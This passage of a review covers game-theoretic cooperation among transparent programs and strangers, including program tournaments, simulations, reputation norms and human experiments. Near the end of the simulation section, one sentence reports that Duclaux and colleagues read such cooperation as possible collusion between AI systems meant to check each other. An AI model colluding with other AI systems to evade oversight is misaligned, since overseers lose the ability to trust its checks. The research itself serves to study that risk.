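A less tailored score can rule out unfair outcomes. Suppose the score treats both players alike and is lowest for exact copies, and a program can look as different as possible from its opponent whatever strategy it plays. Then, in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, both players get the same payoff in every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. If Bob did better than Alice, she could submit a copy of his program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this theorem requires g = l, so it doesn't cover the running example.

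This is close to the result conjectured for limited views, but it doesn't guarantee efficiency, because even the best equilibrium can fall short of full cooperation. If g = l = 1 and the random part of the score is normally distributed, the threshold programs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium, and each player gets at most 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1, mutual defection gave each −5, and players could choose anything between cooperation and defection. The two networks took turns improving their own payoff against the other's current behaviour. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies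 of itself and against random opponents. The networks then cooperated almost fully, but partly unlearned this cooperation once they trained against each other. Twenty-six of these runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

### Programs with linked parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, ask when such step-by-step learning leads to cooperation. Each player chooses a number, a for Alice and b for Bob, from a fixed range. Their programs then cooperate with probabilities

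- σ(a + c·b) for Alice,
- σ(b + c·a) for Bob,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling c measures how strongly each program responds to the other player's number. If c = 0, Alice can change her behaviour without affecting Bob's, as in the base game.

Suppose both numbers are 0, so both programs cooperate half the time. If Alice raises a slightly, her own probability of cooperating rises, and Bob's rises c times as much. Each unit of additional cooperation by her program lowers her payoff by (g + l)/2, because she meets a cooperator half the time and a defector half the time. Each unit of additional cooperation by Bob's raises it by (2 + g + l)/2. She therefore gains by raising a if

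c > (g + l)/(2 + g + l).

The threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, both in the running example and with the swapped numbers, which Todorov and colleagues use in their Prisoner's Dilemma. In their simulations, players who started near the midpoint and repeatedly adjusted their numbers toward a higher payoff switched from defection to cooperation close to this threshold.

The condition describes the direction in which learning starts but doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues give an example with c = 0.7 and numbers between −5 and 5. If both players choose 5, their programs almost always cooperate. But if Alice switches to −5, Bob's program still cooperates with probability σ(5 − 3.5), or about 82%, so she gains by switching. With c = 1.5, this probability falls to about 8%, and both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium.

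In the basic model, the players can't choose the coupling. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn it, using small neural networks. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, while those that started without any coupling did not reliably learn to cooperate. The model assumes that each program has full access to the other player's number. The effect of partial or noisy access is still an open question.

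### Disclosure on conditions

A player may also want to control what others see, because information that makes an agreement possible can be used against her. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries that may go to war over territory. The first proposes a division, but only the second knows whether its own army is strong. Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

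Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The second country would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 or 0.3 to it. If the first country thinks there is only a 10% chance that the second is strong, its best offer is 0.3. A strong country refuses, and they fight. The first country gets only 0.1, although it could have kept 0.3 by offering 0.7.

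Admitting the inspectors unconditionally doesn't solve the problem. If an attack on the weak point lowers the second country's payoff by 0.2, a strong country that reveals its strength gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it would rather fight.

A conditional device can avoid the war. The second country commits to admit inspectors only if the first country's device commits to offer a strong opponent 0.75 and not to attack the weak point. If the second country is strong, it then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the first keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1.

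DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices that make both actions and disclosure conditional. If all players submit the prescribed devices, they share their private information and follow the plan. If one player submits anything else, the others punish her and share their information only with each other, because she might be able to avoid the punishment if she knew it. The players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them, whatever her private information, at least what she could expect under this punishment. The contracts in Peters and Szentes's model disclose unconditionally, so they support fewer outcomes.

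Like CliqueBot, these devices depend on exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a version of grounded FairBot that checks whether the other programs disclose their information and follow the plan. The programs need shared random numbers so that their simulations stop. A player can gain by deviating, but by no more than (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

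The players must also be able to show their programs without revealing the information the programs are supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure box. The box would report only the actions and disclosures the programs had agreed to, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

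## Computer simulations and tournaments

Many of the models so far allow both cooperation and universal defection in equilibrium, and the theorems rarely show which a population will reach. Simulations start from a mixture of strategies and let the successful ones spread. Their results depend on which strategies are in the starting mixture and in what proportions.

The standard model of how strategies spread is replicator dynamics. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ its average payoff against the current population, and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The share changes at the rate xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), so a strategy grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In the earlier mixture of CliqueBot and AlwaysDefect, a CliqueBot share of x gives CliqueBot an average payoff of x and the whole population an average of x², so CliqueBot grows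 at the rate x²(1 − x). It always takes over eventually, but it grows slowly at first because rare CliqueBots seldom meet each other. From a share of 1%, they need about 103 units of time to reach half the population, and from 0.1% about 1,005. Replicator dynamics can't introduce a strategy that is missing from the start, so some simulations add random mutations.

### Image scores

Nowak and Sigmund published the best-known simulation of visible histories in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). In each generation, 100 players met in about 125 random pairs, and one player in each pair could help the other. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each player had a public score that started at 0 and stayed between −5 and 5. It rose by one point when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused.

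A strategy was a number k between −5 and 6, and a player helped anyone whose score was at least k, so players with k = −5 helped everybody and players with k = 6 helped nobody. Successful players had more offspring, who inherited the strategy but not the score. The population began as a random mixture of strategies, and in fewer than 200 generations it consisted almost entirely of players with k = 0, who helped newcomers and anyone with a better score.

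With mutations, cooperation came and went in cycles. When everybody helps, players who help unconditionally do as well as those who check scores, so unconditional helpers can become more common by chance. Defectors then exploit them and spread, until players who check scores recover.

The theorems on first-order records explain why this cooperation is fragile. If two players each decide whether to help the other, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which g and l are both 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. This is the boundary case in which universal defection is the only strict equilibrium.

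In *Evolution of Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) objected that only Alice's own score affects how others treat her, so she does best to help when her score needs improving and refuse when it doesn't, whoever her partner is. They simulated a population divided into groups and concluded that a strategy based on good standing usually beats image scoring. They attributed part of image scoring's earlier success to chance, which has a large influence in a population of 100.

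### Eight norms and private opinions

Standing is only one way to judge justified and unjustified defections. In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every rule that labels a player good or bad based on the player's action, the player's current label and the partner's label. These make eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for judging. A player's action can depend on both players' labels, which makes four cases and 2⁴ = 16 rules for acting. For each of the 4,096 combinations, they calculated whether players with a different rule for acting could invade, given occasional errors.

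Eight combinations were stable and kept cooperation high. Ohtsuki and Iwasa analysed them further in *The Leading Eight* (2006). All eight norms agree on these points:

- Whoever cooperates with a good player is good afterwards.
- Whoever defects on a good player is bad afterwards.
- A good player who defects on a bad one remains good.

The norms differ in how they judge a good player who cooperates with a bad one, and in how they judge cooperation and defection when both players are bad. These three yes-or-no choices give eight norms. Under all of them, a bad player can become good again by cooperating with a good one, so a single error does not exclude a player forever, as it would with permanent punishment.

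Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information*. In their simulations, each player kept private opinions, missed some meetings and misperceived some actions. Players following each of the eight norms competed with players who always cooperate and players who always defect. Most of the norms were no longer stable, and cooperation could fall considerably even when a norm survived.

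Under stern judging, the strictest of the eight, a disagreement about one player can lead to a disagreement about another. Its followers approve of cooperating with good players and defecting on bad ones, and disapprove of everything else. Suppose Alice defects on Dan, whom Bob considers good and Carol considers bad. Bob will then think Alice is bad, and Carol will think she is good.

Let x be the chance that Bob and Carol disagree about a random player, and e the chance that exactly one of them misperceives an action. They will disagree about Alice if they already disagree about Dan or if one of them misperceives her action, but not if both happen, because the two effects then cancel out. After each player has acted once more, the chance of disagreement is

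x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e.

If each observer misperceives 5% of actions, two observers who start in full agreement have a 9.5% chance of disagreeing after one round, 17% after two and 44% after ten. With any positive error rate, the chance approaches 50%, where opinions are no better than chance and defectors get as much help as everybody else.

Disagreement spreads more slowly under milder norms. If people approve of all cooperation, their opinions of Dan matter only when Alice defects on him, which is rare in a cooperative population. *Computational Evolution of Social Norms in Well-Mixed and Group-Structured Populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) simulates competition among all norms of the type that Ohtsuki and Iwasa studied. Cooperation was hard to maintain in a single well-mixed population, but it could emerge when the population consisted of groups. Under the most successful norm in that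 setting, people approved of all cooperation and disapproved of defection unless it was a justified punishment.

More detailed opinions also help. In *Quantitative Assessment Can Stabilize Indirect Reciprocity under Imperfect Information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced the two labels with a numerical score and a threshold. A single misperception then rarely moves anyone across the threshold, and four of the eight norms coped with private and unreliable information. The exact stability conditions that Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase published in 2025 still assume that everyone agrees on reputations. The list of stable norms is therefore well established for public reputations, but a norm's success under private opinions depends on how people form and combine those opinions. A platform that shows everybody the same rating avoids this problem, although the rating can still be wrong.

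### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013 the online forum LessWrong held a tournament to which anyone could submit a program. Each program played one round against each of the others, but not against a copy of itself. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose an action. A lone defector got 3 points, mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone cooperator got 0, so g = l = 1 on the scale used here. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as a cooperator, while its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

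*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Margaret Sy won with 39 points and a program that defected with 80% probability, though it happened to defect in 19 of its 20 matches. The programs in second and third place defected with 50% probability.

With only one round per pair, luck mattered a great deal. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperate, and these identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28 points. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times. The table shows some of the results.

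| Entrant | Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates with CooperateBot, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Copies a simulated action after an extra check on the opponent | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defects 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tosses a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| caa | Cooperates only with programs that cooperate with everyone it tests | 32 | 31.1 |
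| nshepperd | Checks whether the opponent would return cooperation | 25 | 26.6 |
| HonoreDB | Tests the opponent against a disguised DefectBot | 23 | 26.4 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 24 | 26.1 |

Quinn's nine-second pause was a trap for programs that simulate their opponents. Any program that ran Quinn's twice exceeded the time limit and got 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Such tricks are possible because running time on real computers is observable and limited, which the theorems on simulation leave out. Selbram's program was meant to cooperate with others that simulated it properly, but it defected in every match of the original tournament.

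If every program had cooperated, each would have scored 40. No program averaged that much in the reruns. The average over all programs was about 29.5, or 1.47 per round, roughly halfway between the scores for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

Several entrants tried to judge opponents by how they treated others, as PrudentBot does. HonoreDB's program simulated the opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise, it copied the opponent's simulated action. Nshepperd had planned to cooperate only with programs that would cooperate back and defect on DefectBot. He dropped the second test because exploiting CooperateBot would make other programs defect on his, and regretted this when three CooperateBots were entered. His program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code itself.

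Reading an opponent's code can still help, even though the random programs succeeded. Suppose a program simulates its opponent once and copies the result. Against it, CooperateBot gets 2 points, a coin-tosser averages 1.5, and a program that defects 80% of the time averages 1.2. Randomising therefore lowers a player's score against such a program. It worked in the tournament because many opponents cooperated anyway. One entrant concluded that people who wrote complicated programs had expected complicated opponents and prepared too little for simple ones.

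In a single tournament, a program can also score well by exploiting others that would soon disappear if successful programs became more common. Several readers therefore suggested a contest over many generations.

### Agents that learn

Learning algorithms might find good programs without anyone writing them. In *Learning in Two-Player Games between Transparent Opponents*, Hutter (2020) let two agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and adjust their policies after each round. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, each had to have a probability of at least ε of acting without looking at the other, as grounded FairBot does.

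Agents that can see each other's policies still fail to learn cooperation if each simply improves its own payoff against the other's current policy. At first, neither policy responds much to the other, so each agent does better by defecting. Once both defect, a small change towards conditional cooperation brings little benefit. Hutter therefore used algorithms that also anticipate how an agent's change to its policy will affect its opponent's next change. These agents reliably learned to cooperate when policies were visible. They did much worse in chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. Each agent tried to steer the other towards its own preferred outcome, and sometimes both ended up with the worst outcome.

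The starting point also mattered for the neural networks in the studies by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues and by Todorov and colleagues. Learners can thus keep or improve a conditional strategy more easily than discover one.

### Eight programs in one population

Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem of discovery by starting with a fixed library of programs. Some come from the 2013 tournament, and one of them, OBot, uses the same rule as caa's entry. The payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, so g = l = 0.5.

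The only input to the simulation is what each pair of programs would do, which Duclaux and colleagues had already proved for all but two pairs of different programs in the library. The table describes the eight programs and gives the average rescaled payoff each would earn if all eight were equally common.

| Program | Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate | 0.94 |
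| TitForTatBot | Does to the opponent what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | 0.81 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0.69 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 0.44 |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies it | 0.44 |
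| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect | 0.44 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0.38 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | 0.00 |

The average over all programs is 0.52, so only the first three would grow at first. DupocBot does at least as well as TitForTatBot against every program in the library. DefectBot does better than DupocBot only against CooperateBot. OBot's early success depends on programs that it can exploit, and it earns nothing against DupocBot or copies of itself.

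The equilibria of this game form three groups. In the first, everybody cooperates. In the second, which contains a single symmetric equilibrium, half the players use CooperateBot, a third use OBot and a sixth use EBot. Both players then cooperate in 11/18 of meetings, or about 61%, and the average rescaled payoff is 0.75. In the third, everybody defects, and players use DefectBot either alone or mixed with up to one-third OBot.

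Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot, usually together with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both. All three cooperate with each other and get 1, but two other programs limit the mixture:

- DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and earns 1.5 times CooperateBot's share. This is more than 1 if the share exceeds two-thirds.
- OBot exploits TitForTatBot, cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 0 against DupocBot. It earns more than 1 if there are more than two TitForTatBots for each DupocBot.

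If CooperateBot has its maximum share of two-thirds, the other two programs share the remaining third, and at least a third of that must be DupocBot. DupocBot's share is therefore never below 1/9. This minority is enough to protect a population made up mostly of unconditional cooperators.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibria a population reaches by drawing 1,000 starting populations at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and applying replicator dynamics to each. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them, and DupocBot was the only survivor in eight. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%. With 95% confidence, at least 99.6% of such starting populations lead to cooperation.

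These starting populations favour DupocBot, whose share averages 12.5% and is below 1% in only about one population in fourteen. If DupocBot were newly invented, it would be much rarer, and because it earns nothing against DefectBot, it would spread as slowly as CliqueBot does. The simulation also has no mutations or chance events. The three surviving programs cooperate with one another and earn the same, so in a finite population CooperateBot's share could drift above two-thirds by chance. Defectors could then spread again, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation.

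### Other libraries and the missing proofs

The result can depend on which programs are in the library. Every sampled population still reached cooperation when CupodBot was removed, but not when Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs to the original eight. Each troll cooperates with every program except one. One troll defects only on DupocBot and cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 1.5 against it and DupocBot scores 0. With the trolls present, 97.5% of the 1,000 populations reached cooperation, and 23 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

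Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share back to 100%. One of them, the CIMCIC described earlier, treats all eight original programs exactly as DupocBot does, but the troll doesn't recognise it as a target. A population is thus harder to undermine if its conditional cooperators use different code.

The results also depend on an assumption about two unproved outcomes. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot would defect on DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that its own search against DefectBot would fail, so this is one of the nine open pairings. The same problem arises with EBot. In the main simulations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof is too long, so DupocBot defects on both and gets 1.5.

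Under the opposite assumption, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot. Its average payoff in an equal mix falls from 0.94 to 0.81, the same as TitForTatBot's. Two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but no sampled population reached either. Full cooperation prevailed in 95.9% of the populations, and the other 41 were still at full defection at the end. The assumption therefore makes little difference when programs see each other's full code.

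### How much the programs must see

Duclaux and colleagues also gave the same eight programs only a belief about the opponent, using the transparency maps from the previous section. This belief assigns more probability to programs similar to the real opponent. A program cooperates if it believes, with probability at least α, that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call α the program's caution.

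They measured similarity in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs a given pair would treat differently. OBot and DefectBot, for example, differ only in how they treat CooperateBot. The syntactic measure counts how many changes to the structure of one program's source code would turn it into the other.

The level of transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. At a level of 0.48, 1.56 bits remain, about as much uncertainty as with three equally likely programs.

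With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, cooperation appeared abruptly between levels of 0.47 and 0.48. At 0.47, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population ended there. At 0.48, full cooperation was an equilibrium, and every population reached it. The table gives the lowest level that allowed full cooperation, in steps of 0.01. It also gives the number of equally likely opponents that would leave as much uncertainty as the behavioural signal does.

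| Caution | Behavioural signals | Equally likely opponents left | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need clearer information, and programs that require certainty need full information. Similar code is a more useful signal than similar behaviour when caution is low, but a less useful one when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

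At and above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of behavioural signals, such as levels from 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution of 0.8. There, DupocBot, CupodBot, EBot and TitForTatBot rose and fell in cycles, and in the long run both players cooperated in about a fifth of meetings.

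The single thresholds depend on the assumption that the missing proofs are too long. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But when caution is high, cooperative equilibria also exist in some ranges of low transparency, followed by ranges with no such equilibria. Increasing transparency can therefore end cooperation before a further increase restores it.

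The numbers also depend on which programs are in the library. Adding a ninth would change the distances between programs, the beliefs they receive and the transparency scale. Duclaux and colleagues varied the library only under full transparency, so a level of 0.48 has no special meaning for other programs. The scale also assumes that all eight programs are equally likely, which stops being true once some of them spread. Duclaux and colleagues interpret such cooperation as collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so they see a high threshold as a safeguard.

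## Experiments with people and evidence from markets

Duclaux and colleagues chose which programs their simulated populations contained. In an experiment with people, the subjects choose their own strategies, while the researchers control the payoffs, the matching and what each player learns about a partner. The researchers can therefore see whether strangers reach any of the equilibria in the theorems.

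### Fixed partners and strangers

For *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs rescale to g = l = 1. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9. When a game ended, a new one began, and each session lasted about 100 rounds.

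In some groups of 14, subjects kept the same partner throughout a game. In others, a computer drew new anonymous pairs every round, and nobody saw a partner's history. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases. Permanent punishment supports it between fixed partners. With these payoffs, contagion, in which defection spreads from player to player, supports it among strangers in groups of up to 30.

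In the first round, 48% of subjects with fixed partners and 43% of strangers cooperated, a difference that could be due to chance. But cooperation between fixed partners rose from 46% in the first half of the session to 63% in the second, while among strangers it fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. Groups of six strangers cooperated only slightly more, at 15% overall. Duffy and Ochs also changed the matching rule halfway through some sessions. Groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost at once when they became strangers, and groups of strangers began to cooperate when they got fixed partners. Since the same people changed their behavior when only the matching changed, the matching must have caused the difference.

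Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation in smaller groups. In their experiment, 160 Purdue University students played in anonymous groups of four, with new pairs in every round and a 0.95 probability that the game would continue after each round. The payoffs were 25 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection, 30 for a lone defector and 5 for a lone cooperator, so g = l = 1/3. Subjects who saw only their own matches cooperated 59.5% of the time, rising from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two.

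When Camera and Casari enlarged the groups to 14, the cooperation rate was only 23.6%. These groups played one game instead of five, so they had less time to learn, but the small groups had already done far better in their first two games. Impatience doesn't explain the difference. Defection takes about four rounds to spread through 14 people, and 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, well above the g/(1 + g) = 1/4 that contagion roughly requires. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't reliably predict whether people will reach it.

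In a group of four, a player meets the same person again in one round out of three, so these subjects were not really strangers. Camera and Casari let some groups see everybody's past actions without names, which made no difference to cooperation (58.6%). Other groups saw the actions with names attached, and cooperation rose to 81.5%. However, these subjects mostly defected against people who had cheated them personally and paid little attention to what a partner had done to others. The higher rate therefore seems to come more from ordinary retaliation between people who expect to meet again than from cooperation based on records.

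| Experiment | Group size | What players could see | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs, fixed partners | 14 | Own matches | 54.9% |
| Duffy and Ochs, random partners | 14 | Own matches | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs, random partners | 14 | Also the partner's last action | 17.3% |
| Camera and Casari, random partners | 14 | Own matches | 23.6% |
| Camera and Casari, random partners | 4 | Own matches | 59.5% |
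| Camera and Casari, random partners | 4 | Also all actions, with names | 81.5% |

### What a partner's record adds

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) describes an early experiment on records. Subjects saw how often a person had given to others and how often they had refused, and gave more to those who had been generous. The experiment lasted only six rounds.

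Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied how much the subjects could see. In each of 14 rounds, one member of a pair could keep $0.25 (in the low-cost version) or $0.75 (in the high-cost version), or give it up so that the other received $1.25. If both members of a pair had this choice, they would be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with g = l = 0.25 in the low-cost version and g = l = 1.5 in the high-cost version. The 192 students at Penn State University knew that they would never meet the same person twice.

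Even without information about the receiver, subjects gave 75% of the time at low cost and 19% at high cost. Everyone also knew the game would end after round 14, so self-interested players who reasoned backwards from the end would never have given anything. Some people are evidently generous to strangers anyway, so the effect of a record has to be measured against how often people give without one.

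In the high-cost version, subjects gave least without information, more when they saw the receiver's last action (a first-order record), and most when they also saw whether the person the receiver had faced was a giver or a keeper (a second-order record). In the low-cost version, the second-order record again led to the most giving, but the first-order record had no clear benefit.

With the second-order record, subjects could take the receiver's reasons into account. The table shows how often they gave, depending on the receiver's last action.

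| Receiver's last action | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to a giver | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to a keeper | 80% | 49% |
| Kept the money from a keeper | 75% | 32% |
| Kept the money from a giver | 50% | 29% |

If subjects judged each other by standing, they would treat someone who had refused to help a keeper better than someone who had refused to help a giver. They did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 75% in particular is based on few cases, because the averages Bolton and colleagues report imply that only about a tenth of the justified refusals came from the low-cost version. There is somewhat better evidence that subjects gave less to people who had helped a keeper (p = 0.08 at low cost and 0.06 at high cost). This fits stern judging, under which it is bad to help people with a bad reputation.

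Second-order records helped mainly by increasing the reward for giving. Averaged over both costs, receivers who had given last time got a gift in 60% of cases with first-order records and 80% with second-order records. For receivers who had kept the money, the figures were 39% and 35%.

Fourteen rounds are too few to show whether this would last. In sessions about seven times as long, run by Duffy and Ochs, strangers who saw their partner's last action cooperated 17.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 7.5% without information. Other strangers saw the average payoff in their partner's last match, which reveals whether neither, one or both of the players defected. They cooperated 17.6% of the time, a small but significant improvement. Duffy and Ochs also describe an experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) in which disclosing past behaviour had a large effect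 on cooperation at first, but cooperation declined as subjects gained experience.

More cooperation was possible in theory. Under Takahashi's approach, players need to know only their partner's last action when g = l. With the payoffs and continuation probability that Duffy and Ochs used, players would always cooperate with someone who has just cooperated, and would cooperate 4/9 of the time with someone who has just defected. A newcomer in such a population would have no reason to defect. The subjects had all the information this equilibrium requires but didn't reach it.

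### Which strategies people follow

Contagion deters cheating only if nearly everybody passes the defection on, and it describes just part of what people do. In the anonymous groups of four, Camera and Casari estimate that seeing a partner defect made a subject 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate afterwards, and the effect lasted more than five rounds. But about 40% of individual choices didn't fit a strategy of this kind. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) later conclude in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* that permanent punishment describes individual play badly and that subjects use widely different strategies.

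People who have been cheated may also stop cooperating without meaning to deter anyone. Bolton and colleagues found that subjects gave 71% of the time if they had received a gift in their last turn as receiver and 33% if they hadn't. They suggest contagion or a preference for fairness could explain this.

The same finding is also evidence against Takahashi's equilibrium, in which a player's action depends on her partner's record and not on how others have treated her. Heller and Mohlin cite an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) as further evidence that people don't play equilibria based on indifference.

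Heller and Mohlin find support for their rule in four experiments, in which subjects defected more often the more defections they saw. This is weak support, because nearly every strategy that uses records implies the same tendency. The rule's distinctive prediction is that most people overlook one defection and hardly anyone overlooks two. To test it, researchers would have to report how subjects responded to each number of defections and compare those responses with the predicted ones.

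Their prediction about payoffs has hardly been tested either, since most of these experiments have g = l, on the border between games where first-order records should sustain cooperation and games where they shouldn't. In these experiments, Heller and Mohlin report cooperation rates of 50% to 75% when subjects see three to six past actions. They know of one experiment off the border, by Gong and Yang (2014), with g = 0.8 and l = 0.4. Cooperation there was only 30% to 50%, even though subjects saw ten past actions and also what the partner had known about his opponents at the time. The lower rate is in the predicted direction, but the comparison is between different laboratories, and the gain g was large in itself, not only relative to l. The model also strictly predicts no cooperation at all in this game.

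A better test would raise l while keeping g fixed, once with fixed partners and once with strangers. Experiments suggest that fixed partners are likely to cooperate when δ exceeds (g + l)/(1 + g + l), which is 0.6 in the running example. This threshold rises with l, so a higher l should make cooperation less likely between fixed partners but more likely between strangers. Heller and Mohlin propose groups of at least ten people who play at least 50 rounds.

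In an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher, described by Bolton and colleagues, only half of the subjects could build a reputation at any time. Strategic concern for reputation drove much of the giving, but subjects also rewarded generous people when they had no reputation of their own to gain. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, each additional gift lowered a subject's total earnings by about 9 cents. It would have lowered them by 50 cents on average if nobody had responded, so others repaid most of the cost of giving.

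People also punish in ways that the theorems for self-interested players rule out. In another version of their experiment, Camera and Casari let subjects pay 5 points after each match to take 10 points from their partner. Nobody outside the match could see the punishment, so a selfish player would never do it. Yet cooperators punished 58% of the defectors they met, and cooperation rose from 59.5% to 74.2%. Punishment used up some of the gain from this cooperation, so earnings rose only from 59.5% to 65.2% of the largest possible gain over mutual defection.

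The option to punish seems to have worked largely because it let people punish a defector without defecting themselves. Cooperators who had just paid to punish a defector cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had not punished the defection. Clark and colleagues' option of leaving a partner has a similar advantage in theory.

### People who commit to a condition

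Part of the experiment by Duffy and Ochs comes close to a program game. Before the repeated games, 42 subjects, in three groups of 14, each stated how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate before they would too, or answered "never". Separately, each chose an action for a single round. The computer then formed pairs and picked one member of each. It set that person's action by applying their condition to the number of others who had chosen to cooperate, and used the other member's chosen action unchanged.

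Of the 42 subjects, 14 said they would never cooperate, one was willing to cooperate whatever the others did, and 27 would cooperate only if enough of the others did. Among the 28 who were willing to cooperate, the median requirement was that eight of the other 13 cooperate. In the single round, 11 of the 42 cooperated. In the repeated games that followed, with random partners and no records, the 28 cooperated 6.5% of the time and the 14 who had answered "never" cooperated 1.4% of the time. For the 28, stated conditions and forecasts of the others' behaviour correctly predicted 84% of choices, so their low rate of cooperation mostly reflected pessimism about what the others would do.

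Many people would cooperate if they expected enough others to, but each waits for the rest. In the group with seven potential cooperators, anyone who required more than six others to cooperate would not have been satisfied even if all seven had done so. The conditions also depended on the group as a whole, so a subject couldn't commit to cooperate with a cooperative partner and defect on a selfish one. Because the conditions depended on actions that others had chosen unconditionally, they avoided the circularity that programs like FairBot have to resolve. The experiment shows that people have conditional strategies, but it doesn't test what they would do if they could read a partner's condition before setting their own.

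### Seller ratings on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. Bolton and colleagues cite the site's large volume of trade and its profits as signs that the ratings work, but these may be due to other things, such as secure payment or a wide choice of goods. Sellers with good ratings may also describe their goods better or answer questions faster, so simply comparing their prices with those of other sellers doesn't isolate the effect of the rating.

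In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues isolated the effect of a seller's reputation with a field experiment. An established seller of vintage postcards offered matched lots, some under his usual name and others under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they saw the established name. Because the same man sold similar goods under all the names, the difference must have come from the name buyers saw and the history attached to it.

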